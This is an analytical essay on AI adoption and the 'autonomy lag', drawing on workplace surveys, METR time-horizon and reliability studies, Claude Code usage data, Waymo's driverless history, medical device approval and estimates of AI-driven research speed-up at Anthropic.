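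FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that the share of work hours with AI assistance rose by about half between late 2024 and mid-2026, from 4.1% to 6.3%. Most of the increase came from new users. The share of workers who had used AI in the past week grew by 39%, while assisted hours per user grew by about a tenth.

The share of all work hours that people said AI saved them rose from 1.6% to 2.2%. As a share of the hours in which they used AI, however, the reported savings fell from 39% to 35%, although the models improved greatly over the period. These are rough self-reports, and newer users may be less skilled. But the result makes sense if most people still use AI for short tasks such as drafting an email, because a model that can now complete a twelve-hour programming task is little better at those than earlier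 models were.

**Surveys of businesses give both lower and higher figures.** *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a Census Bureau estimate that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that the Census figure has since reached a quarter, and is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. TechInformed reports that a November 2025 survey of senior business leaders implies that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI.

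Differences in firm size could explain much of this gap. Suppose nine firms have 5 employees each, a tenth has 455, and only the largest uses AI. Then 10% of firms have adopted AI, but that firm employs 91% of the workers. TechInformed also lists differences in wording, in how much use counts as adoption, and in what respondents know about their own firm.

Fewer firms report a financial effect from AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, however small, and that this share had not grown.

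**There is much less evidence on the use of agents.** Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", which doesn't distinguish people who run coding agents all day from people who ask a chatbot for synonyms. The best available figure is OpenAI's count of weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work, about 3% of ChatGPT's total. It covers only one company and includes people who check every step their agent takes. If most people who rely on an agent also use AI every working day, Gallup's 16% is a rough upper limit on their share of American employees, and the true share is probably far lower.

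### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor, as quoted in the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), argue from the same surveys that AI is spreading slowly. They note that although 40% of adults had used AI by August 2024, most used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They also object that the comparison with the computer ignores price and intensity of use. A household that had paid for a computer in 1984 had good reason to use it often, but anyone can try a chatbot once for free. They think AI adoption may have been much slower than computer adoption, depending on the measure.

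Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay partly to the time people need to change how they work and learn to avoid the tool's risks. They also attribute it to organisations and institutions, which took decades to adapt to earlier general-purpose technologies.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from comparing people who do the same work. In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they performed and which ones they regularly used AI for (*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026). For two in five tasks, more than 20% of the workers who performed the task regularly used AI for it, but that share did not exceed 70% for any task.

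If limited capability were the main obstacle, people with the same task should mostly make the same choice about whether to use a tool. A task description may hide differences in their work, as in Patel's example of the biologist who has to judge dots on slides. But such differences would have to be very common to explain why so many people don't use a tool that their colleagues find useful.

Bick and colleagues also compared actual use with published scores that predict which work AI can affect. The scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than the scores predicted, possibly because of weaker technical skills or rules on compliance and data privacy. Use was higher than predicted in occupations where workers have a lot of freedom to decide how they work. These explanations are tentative,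 but the strongest evidence against the third premise would be the same technology spreading further where fewer rules restrict it, and these findings come close to that.

Other results from Bick and colleagues suggest that people will use AI for more of their work. Experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and people whose jobs include a task where AI is popular are more likely to use it for their other tasks. Bick and colleagues think learning to use AI may take a fixed initial effort, after which each further use takes little. If so, part of the adoption lag is the time people need to gain experience, and the lag would shrink even if the models stopped improving.

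The figures on work hours have become less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument since they wrote. AI now assists 6.3% of work hours, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power in 1900, sixteen years after their first use in a factory. The comparison is biased in AI's favour, because a motor did all the work of driving its machines while AI only assists. But both figures measure how much people use the technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor ask, and by that kind of measure AI adoption is not obviously slow.

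It is too early to tell from the trend how long wide use will take. The assisted share of work hours will reach half in about 2061 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or in about 2034 if it keeps growing by the same percentage each year.

### Why AI might spread faster

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI is closer to social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years, than to electricity or the personal computer. It also argues that surveys of adults leave out AI that companies build into their own systems, and probably miss the heaviest users. This objection is especially relevant to autonomous systems, because a clerk may not know that an AI system has already sorted the insurance claims on the screen, and surveys of users don't cover an agent that works overnight without a user.

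The essay accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion, but it mainly disputes whether slow diffusion makes AI a normal technology. It argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI. However, a delay has the same effect on the timing of deployment whether it comes from the technology or from the institutions that have to adopt it.

A stronger reason to expect AI to spread quickly is that it runs on devices people already own. A factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electric motors had to build a new factory, but an office can start using an AI system on its existing laptops. The office avoids the expense of new equipment, but it still has to reorganise its work to get the full benefit. An employee who uses a chatbot in an otherwise unchanged job gets only part of it, as did factory owners who attached electric motors to their old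 shafts.

Most firms do not yet seem to be planning a major reorganization around AI. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption* reports that most businesses surveyed in its region expect AI to cause little or no change in staffing over the next year, though many expect to need different skills. So far, AI has helped firms produce more with their existing staff.

AI may also help with its own installation. A coding agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, move old data into a new format and answer employees' questions about the result, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Patel also argues that a model could read a company's files in minutes. If this works, a better model would be both faster to adopt and more useful once installed.

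The high Census figure for computing firms is consistent with this, since their staff can easily set agents to such work. But coding is also what current models do best, so those firms would probably lead anyway. Agents can help less with decisions such as who is responsible for their mistakes, which approvals to drop and whether to merge two departments. Such decisions were also the slow part of earlier transitions, although a firm founded today could organise itself around AI from the start, just as a new factory in the 1920s could begin with unit drive.

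### Other causes of the fast start

Research progress, existing infrastructure, investment and falling prices could each explain part of AI's quick uptake, and each has different consequences for how quickly autonomous systems will spread.

Existing infrastructure probably explains much of AI's lead over the computer in adoption. A household had to buy a computer before it could use one, while a new ChatGPT user in 2022 needed only a browser. At work, the employer usually paid for the computer, so both technologies cost the user little. If cost to the user explains AI's lead, the lead should be large overall and small at work, as the surveys found. Existing infrastructure makes every new AI product quick to try, but this advantage doesn't grow as the research improves.

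**Investment** lets companies offer AI for less than it costs them. Tech Newsday links the growth in workplace use to a surge in spending, with Alphabet doubling what it spends on AI. Free versions attract people who would not pay, so they raise the number who have tried AI more than the number who depend on it. Some of that use could disappear if investors stopped covering the cost. Agents are more exposed to this risk than chatbots because a long task uses far more computing power than a single answer.

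**Falling prices** are harder to separate from research. Better training was probably part of why gold-medal performance in mathematics became cheap within about a year. Cheaper models of the same ability can spread further, so research can speed up adoption without making the best model more capable. This supports the argument's conclusion but not its third premise, which treats cost as a separate and lesser obstacle.

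None of these causes helps driverless cars and robots as much as it helps software agents, because a company has to build and deploy each machine. Fink and colleagues' figures suggest that the difference can be large. They date the personal computer, the mobile phone and the modern electric car all to 1973, but the average adoption lag was 14 years for the computer and the phone and 37 for the car. Part of the car's longer lag came from waiting for better and cheaper batteries, a kind of delay that research can shorten.

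## How long users take to let AI systems work without supervision

A firm can use a coding agent every day and still have someone approve each of its commands. The autonomy lag ends when this supervision stops, and its length varies widely even between fields that share much of their research. Some programmers let an agent run without approvals in their first few sessions. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began inside Google, took eleven years to offer the public rides without a safety driver.

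These differences are a better test of the third premise than adoption surveys. If limited capability is the main obstacle, we would expect the lag in each field to end soon after its systems become good enough. If checking, liability, regulation or hardware matters more, we would expect users to keep supervising capable systems for years.

### From succeeding half the time to nearly always

Few people would leave an agent alone with work that it gets right half the time. Users need to know how long a task it can complete almost every time, and nobody has measured this well. METR explains that measuring the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

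A rough estimate is possible if the failure rate is constant, meaning that an agent is as likely to fail in the last minute of a task as in the first (in minutes of human working time). Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

*p = 0.5^(t ÷ h)*

where *h* is the 50% horizon. Take a horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR considered reliable in May 2026. The agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, 99% of the time on tasks of 14 minutes, and 99.9% of the time on tasks of 83 seconds.

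The assumption is reasonable if a long task is a chain of steps, any of which can ruin the attempt, but it fits the data only loosely. For GPT-5, METR put the horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted on the forum LessWrong. A constant failure rate would have given 44 minutes. The first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were further off, at 14.5 hours and about one hour, where a constant rate would have given 4 hours 40 minutes for the second figure. (A later correction by METR lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which closes little of that gap.)

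Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

*p = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^k)*

With *k* = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with *k* below 1 failures concentrate near the start. Every model had a *k* below 1, and the strongest ones mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.9. The philosopher Toby Ord, who had originally proposed the constant rate, was convinced by Hamilton's result and withdrew the proposal in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

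The choice of curve matters little near 50% but a great deal at 99%. The table applies three curves to the same 16-hour horizon. Its last row uses METR's type of curve with the slope from the earlier worked example (*β* = 0.6).

| Assumption | Horizon at 80% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5 hours 9 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) | 2 hours 25 minutes | 50 seconds |
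| METR's logistic curve | 3 hours 14 minutes | 5 minutes |

Hamilton found that the falling-rate curve fitted seven models better and METR's curve fitted another seven better, so the data don't establish which is right. Ord estimates that, when fitted to real results, the two curves give horizons for 99% success that differ by a factor of twenty. Ord slightly prefers the more pessimistic curve, but mainly concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

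This uncertainty shifts the forecast by up to 1.5 years. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at about the same pace as those at 50%. In January 2026, it estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days for models since 2023. At that rate, an agent that starts with a 14-minute horizon at 99% reliability would reach eight hours at the same reliability in 1.8 years. Starting from 5 minutes, it would take 2.4 years, and from 50 seconds, 3.3 years.

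An agent's failure rate may fall as it works because tasks differ, even if the agent becomes no steadier. If an agent always completes half its tasks and gets hopelessly stuck early in the other half, its failures will concentrate near the start. GPT-5's results in METR's tests looked partly like this. Such an agent could work alone on the tasks it always completes, but only if someone could identify them in advance.

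The same variation affects what "80% success" means. METR's figure applies roughly to a task of average difficulty for its length, but a manager who delegates work as it arrives will hand over hard tasks too. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long when hard tasks are included.

### Reliability as a separate measurement

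Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability apart from average success. They borrowed the idea from aviation and nuclear engineering, where a regulator asks how a system fails as well as how often. Their twelve metrics fall into four groups:

- *Consistency:* whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness:* whether it still succeeds when a tool breaks, a data format changes or the user rephrases the request.
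- *Predictability:* whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- *Safety:* how often it breaks rules, and how much harm this does.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 research tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times, then faced five rewordings of the instructions and a 20% chance of tool faults.

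Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on GAIA. Agents coped well with broken tools but often failed when a user worded the same request differently. Newer models' confidence estimates matched their average success rate much more closely, but on GAIA the estimates were no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. Users need that distinction to check only the doubtful answers. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, though their reliability had improved less than their accuracy.

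The consistency score makes progress look slower than it is. For a task that an agent completes with frequency *p*, the score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that fails all five attempts scores a perfect 1. If a better model completes three of the five, its score falls to 0.04, and it returns to 1 only when all five succeed. A model that is halfway through learning a set of tasks therefore looks less consistent than one that can't do them. Rabanser and colleagues chose this design because they wanted a measure independent of ability, but a flat score is compatible with agents that are becoming dependable. The study also used only two benchmarks and one harness per agent. Two of its authors, Kapoor and Narayanan, argue that AI will spread slowly.

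The safety findings are more encouraging. The newest models broke rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Developers can often reverse mistakes in software, but a firm that has paid out 10,000 wrong refunds can't easily get the money back. For this reason, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to the list of things to measure in any agent that acts on the outside world.

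In a more recent test, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### How far people let agents run

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams, reports that 68% of agents in production take at most ten steps before a person has to step in, and that 74% of teams rely mainly on people to evaluate the results. The practitioners named reliability as their biggest difficulty. Ten steps is a sensible limit for an imperfect agent. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the agent will complete ten steps without a mistake 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time.

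Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before each action by default, but users can turn approvals off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from the tool and found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Some of that rise may be a selection effect, since people who distrust an agent are unlikely to reach their 750th session.

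Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Experienced users had apparently moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. So the autonomy lag can end while a person is still watching the agent.

The typical turn lasted 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened a little as new users arrived. Anthropic stresses that this growth was smooth across model releases. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". If Anthropic is right, this is evidence against the third premise.

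However, Anthropic also reports that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is what we would expect if people give an agent more freedom because it has improved. Users may need weeks to notice an improvement, which would smooth out the jumps. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it benefits if customers trust the product more.

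When other companies' software called Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. The risk was usually small, because only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Nearly half of all actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

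Liability may be part of the reason. A programmer who accepts bad code mostly harms their own project, but a company is responsible for what its agent tells customers. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

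### Whether checking cancels the benefit

An agent can do most of a task and still save no time, because someone has to review its work. METR tested this in early 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had known for five years on average, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

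Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The projects had high standards, and the developers knew the code so well that the AI could add little to what they knew. They accepted fewer than half of its suggestions, so they spent time reading and correcting code they then threw away.

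METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, over 800 tasks and newer tools. By METR's February 2026 update, the direction had changed:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

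Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the experiment. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. The true speed-up is therefore likely to be larger than measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found signs of this in the data, with a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help most.

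Another problem with the second trial was that some developers couldn't report how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. This is better evidence about autonomy than the estimates are. In early 2025 the participants had worked alongside the AI, but within a year some of them were leaving it alone and coming back to the result.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

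When a program can check an AI system's work, the delay before users let the system work without supervision can almost vanish. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes porting Bun, the widely used tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The 2026 port covered about 535,000 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

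Nobody could have reviewed that code line by line in that time, because reading it once at 500 lines an hour would take over 1,000 hours. A port suits agents because the old program already defines the right behaviour, so tests can compare the two versions automatically. The engineer can then supervise the tests and the plan instead of the code.

The case is favourable in other ways too. Sumner knew the program better than anyone, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025. An ordinary firm may have few tests for its old software and nobody left who understands it. Still, the Bun case shows that a very long task can go from first attempt to finished product with people reading little of the code, if good checks already exist. Reinforcement learning also works well where there are good checks, so research progress and autonomy are both fastest in the same kind of work.

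### Waymo's long approach

Google started its driverless car project in January 2009. The steps after that make up the best-documented autonomy lag of any AI system.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | A blind man rides alone in a Google car on public roads in Austin |
| November 2017 | Waymo announces tests near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat |
| December 2018 | Paid service begins around Phoenix, with safety drivers in the cars |
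| October 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides there to the general public |
| August 2023 | California allows paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco |
| November 2025 | Waymo opens freeway rides to the public |

The cars could complete a trip alone by 2015, but the public had to wait another five years. Law explains little of that wait, since Arizona had few restrictions on driverless cars. Waymo kept its safety drivers because the cars were not dependable enough in rare situations, or because the company could not yet tell whether they were. This is good evidence for the third premise. Reasoning models had no part in it, since the first one appeared almost four years after the safety drivers left.

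In California, the wait for permission delayed Waymo. From November 2022 it could carry the public in San Francisco without a driver, but it could not charge for rides until nine months later. San Francisco also opened almost three years after Phoenix, but stricter rules don't explain that whole gap, because its streets are harder to drive.

Proving that autonomous cars are safe takes a long time, even when the cars are good. Americans drive about 100 million miles for every traffic death. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no more deadly than human drivers. Waymo had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Evidence on injuries comes much sooner because they are far more common than deaths. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271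 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that, over that distance, the company counted 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo describes this as an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

Waymo chose the comparison, but an outside study reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to work with for driverless cars than for human drivers. The errors could favor either side, because people leave many small crashes unreported, which makes human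 drivers look safer, and Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive, which makes Waymo look safer.

By November 2026 Waymo operated in 15 metropolitan areas, and according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) it gave more than half a million rides a week. On 5 November, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

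The regulator objected to a specific, repeated failure, although nobody was hurt at the construction site and Waymo's average record was much better than that of human drivers. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and in June had filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen drives into closed work zones. The regulator noted that the problem had persisted despite the earlier fixes, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows it has solved the problem.

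California's order applied only in California. Waymo could legally have continued on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but it stopped there too, so regulation was not the only obstacle. The underlying obstacle was therefore an unsolved capability problem, which the regulator acted on before the company did. A company also has a strong reason to be cautious where it is allowed to drive, since it could lose permission everywhere after one bad crash in Texas.

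### Robots in factories and simulators

Robots are at an earlier stage than Waymo. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If that rate applies to each part, the robot fails on about one part in 25. At one part every 30 seconds, a worker would have to step in about every 12 minutes, so one worker could supervise several robots but could not leave them unattended. At 99.9% success, a worker would have to step in only about once a shift.

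General-purpose language models can also control robots, though much less dependably. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is impressive for a model built mainly for text and code, and it suggests that progress in reasoning carries over to physical work to some extent. But the tests were in simulation, without worn grippers, oily parts or bystanders who could be injured.

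Capability is the main limit for robots now, but other limits will remain as it improves. A robot maker also has to build, install and repair each machine, and certify that it is safe to stand beside. Better research doesn't directly shorten any of these steps, so robots should reach unsupervised work later than software agents of similar ability.

### Medical approval

In health care, some AI systems need a regulator's approval before they can work without supervision. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system that could make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and decides whether a patient needs a specialist. In a trial with 900 people at ten primary care sites, it detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly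 cleared 91% of the rest.

Approval was only part of the delay, because research first had to make the system more accurate. The company behind it was founded in 2010, and an early version sent too many healthy people to specialists. In 2016 Abràmoff and colleagues published a version that used deep learning, which had already transformed image recognition. This raised the share of healthy patients the system correctly cleared from 59% to 87%. After that, the delay came from the trial and the review, which took a further 18 months.

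Eighteen months is reasonable for a system that could miss a blinding disease, but it is long compared with the time between AI model releases. The regulator aims to decide on new kinds of devices within 150 days of review, not counting the time a company spends answering questions or running its trial. OpenAI released a new numbered model every 52 days in 2025–26, so a medical product built on one of those models would be about three versions behind by the end of the review alone. Developers can agree on some kinds of updates with the regulator in advance, but swapping in a new general-purpose model is a much bigger change.

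Rules depend on what a company says its product is for. People can ask a chatbot about their symptoms the day a new model comes out, as long as the developer does not market it as a diagnostic device. The same model would need a trial and authorisation to diagnose patients in a clinic on its own. The ideal test of the third premise would compare the same system under different rules. This case comes closer to that than Waymo's does, and the rules make a large difference to how soon the model can be used. The comparison is imperfect because a clinic that acts on a diagnosis needs a more reliable answer than a person deciding whether to see a doctor.

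### Which obstacle mattered where

| Work | Main obstacle to unsupervised use | Would better models remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Porting code with good tests | Little, beyond users' habits | Mostly removed already |
| Changing mature code with high standards | Time to check the result | Yes, if people can trust it without reading it |
| Customer service with refunds | Rare costly errors, and liability for them | Partly |
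| Driverless taxis, 2009 to 2020 | Capability, and proof of it | Yes |
| Paid rides in San Francisco, 2022–23 | Permission | No |
| Freeway driving, November 2026 | A specific failure that a regulator would not accept | Yes, once Waymo proves the fix |
| Factory robots | Capability now, hardware later | Only the first |
| Diagnosis without a clinician | Trials and approval | No, once the system is accurate enough |

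The evidence here supports the third premise better than the evidence on adoption did. Capability was the main limit on Waymo in its first decade and still is in robotics, and people who build agents for firms complained most about reliability. In San Francisco, where permission was all that was missing, the delay was only nine months. Patel's view that people mistake missing capabilities for slow diffusion fits these cases fairly well.

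But benchmarks usually don't measure the capability that is missing. These systems could already handle ordinary cases. They couldn't handle the last few per cent, or couldn't recognise their own failures, and Rabanser and colleagues found that recent research has improved these abilities more slowly than average success. A rapidly rising 50% horizon therefore overstates how fast systems are becoming fit to work alone.

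Even after a system becomes reliable, someone has to establish that it is, and better research does not shorten this delay. An agent must complete about 300 tasks without an error to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time, and about 3,000 to show 99.9%. A software firm with automatic tests can run 3,000 tests in an afternoon, but a hospital needs 3,000 patients and a taxi company needs hundreds of millions of miles of driving. A substantially new model also makes much of the earlier evidence obsolete, so where testing is slow, faster releases can leave users with less evidence about the current version.

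## What shorter lags do to the pace of capability change

If the release, adoption and autonomy lags shrink, autonomous systems arrive sooner. The argument's fourth premise is that deployment then speeds up capability growth. That speedup depends on feedback from deployed systems to research, so this section first considers what shorter lags do without that feedback.

### The gap at a constant lag

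Let *H*(*t*) be the capability of the best research model in month *t*, measured by its time horizon, and let it double every *d* months. If deployed systems trail by *L* months, their capability is *H*(*t* − *L*), the level that research had reached *L* months earlier. As a share of the best research model's capability, that is

*H(t − L) ÷ H(t) = 2^(−L/d)*

With a six-month lag and a seven-month doubling time, the share is 55%, so the research model can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the product can. The table gives this ratio for three of METR's doubling-time estimates, which are based on different tasks and starting dates.

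| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 24 months | 11 | 48 | 100 |

When faster research shortens the doubling time, a customer with a six-month lag is still six months behind, but the product's gap in ability grows from 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold. To keep the gap at 1.8-fold, the company would have to cut the lag to about three months.

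Customers also notice a change of pace late. If the doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.6 on 1 January, products with a six-month lag would keep improving at the old pace until July, and the gap between them and the newest systems would widen until then.

### A shorter lag moves dates once

Suppose research capability keeps doubling every seven months while the lag before it reaches products falls steadily from twelve months to six over two years. The lag shrinks by a quarter of a month each month, so products gain 1.25 months of research progress per month. Their capability doubles every 5.6 months instead of every seven, and over the two years it grows 19.5-fold, compared with 10.8-fold at a constant lag.

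The extra speed ends when the lag stops falling. Product capability then doubles every seven months again, and every later capability arrives the same six months sooner than it would have with the original lag.

Faster research, unlike a shorter lag, saves more time the further away a capability is. A task six doublings beyond today's models is 42 months away at a doubling time of seven months and about 22 months away at 3.6 months, a saving of 20 months. For a task twelve doublings away, the saving is 41 months. Removing a six-month lag saves six months in both cases. In the earlier example of a purchasing agent that arrives a year early, the agent's successors would also arrive a year early if the lag had shrunk, but their lead would grow with each generation if research had become permanently faster.

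Faster releases can bring deployment forward by at most the four to eight months that recent training methods take to reach a product. Shortening the adoption and autonomy lags, which are often years long, could bring it forward by more, but this would still be a one-time shift. Deployment can speed up the growth of capabilities only if something from deployed systems feeds back into research.

### Money and data from customers

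Revenue from customers can pay for research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a cycle in which revenue buys the computing power that sustains growth. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and Todd found it growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

The apparent acceleration in those figures could come from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, though neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd considers it an open question whether Anthropic can keep growing this fast once it earns most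 of the revenue.

Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Spending that quadruples every year can sustain exponential progress without making it faster. Releasing products sooner would not change this growth rate much. If Anthropic had earned all its income six months earlier, it could have spent twice as much on any given date, but its spending would still have quadrupled each year.

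Customers also supply usage data, but Cursor gained little from training on live sessions. Driverless cars depend more on such data, so an earlier start on public roads probably speeds up the development of later versions.

### When the user is the AI company

AI that does AI research would add far more to capability progress than either. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that in some economic models, automating this research could compress many years of progress into months, although experts disagreed considerably.

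The lag for this kind of feedback is almost zero, because a company's researchers can use a new model as soon as it works, without having to buy or license it. A general release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have done little for Anthropic's research, because its staff had been using the model since February.

The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for deployment that the public never sees. Until late 2026, most of the evidence on it came from the companies' own statements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI.

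Staff polls are weak evidence. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR criticised the sample size, framing and coarse answer options. METR's earlier trial with software developers had also shown that such impressions can be far from accurate. In the same review, METR faulted Anthropic for overlooking that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating any of it.

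### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

METR's staff examined Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models. Anthropic offered one team member a job during this period. That person declined, and a colleague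 reviewed their work. Brinsa adds that the team did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given access to them, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

The public estimate of the pace of capability change comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

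That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about benchmark difficulty. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

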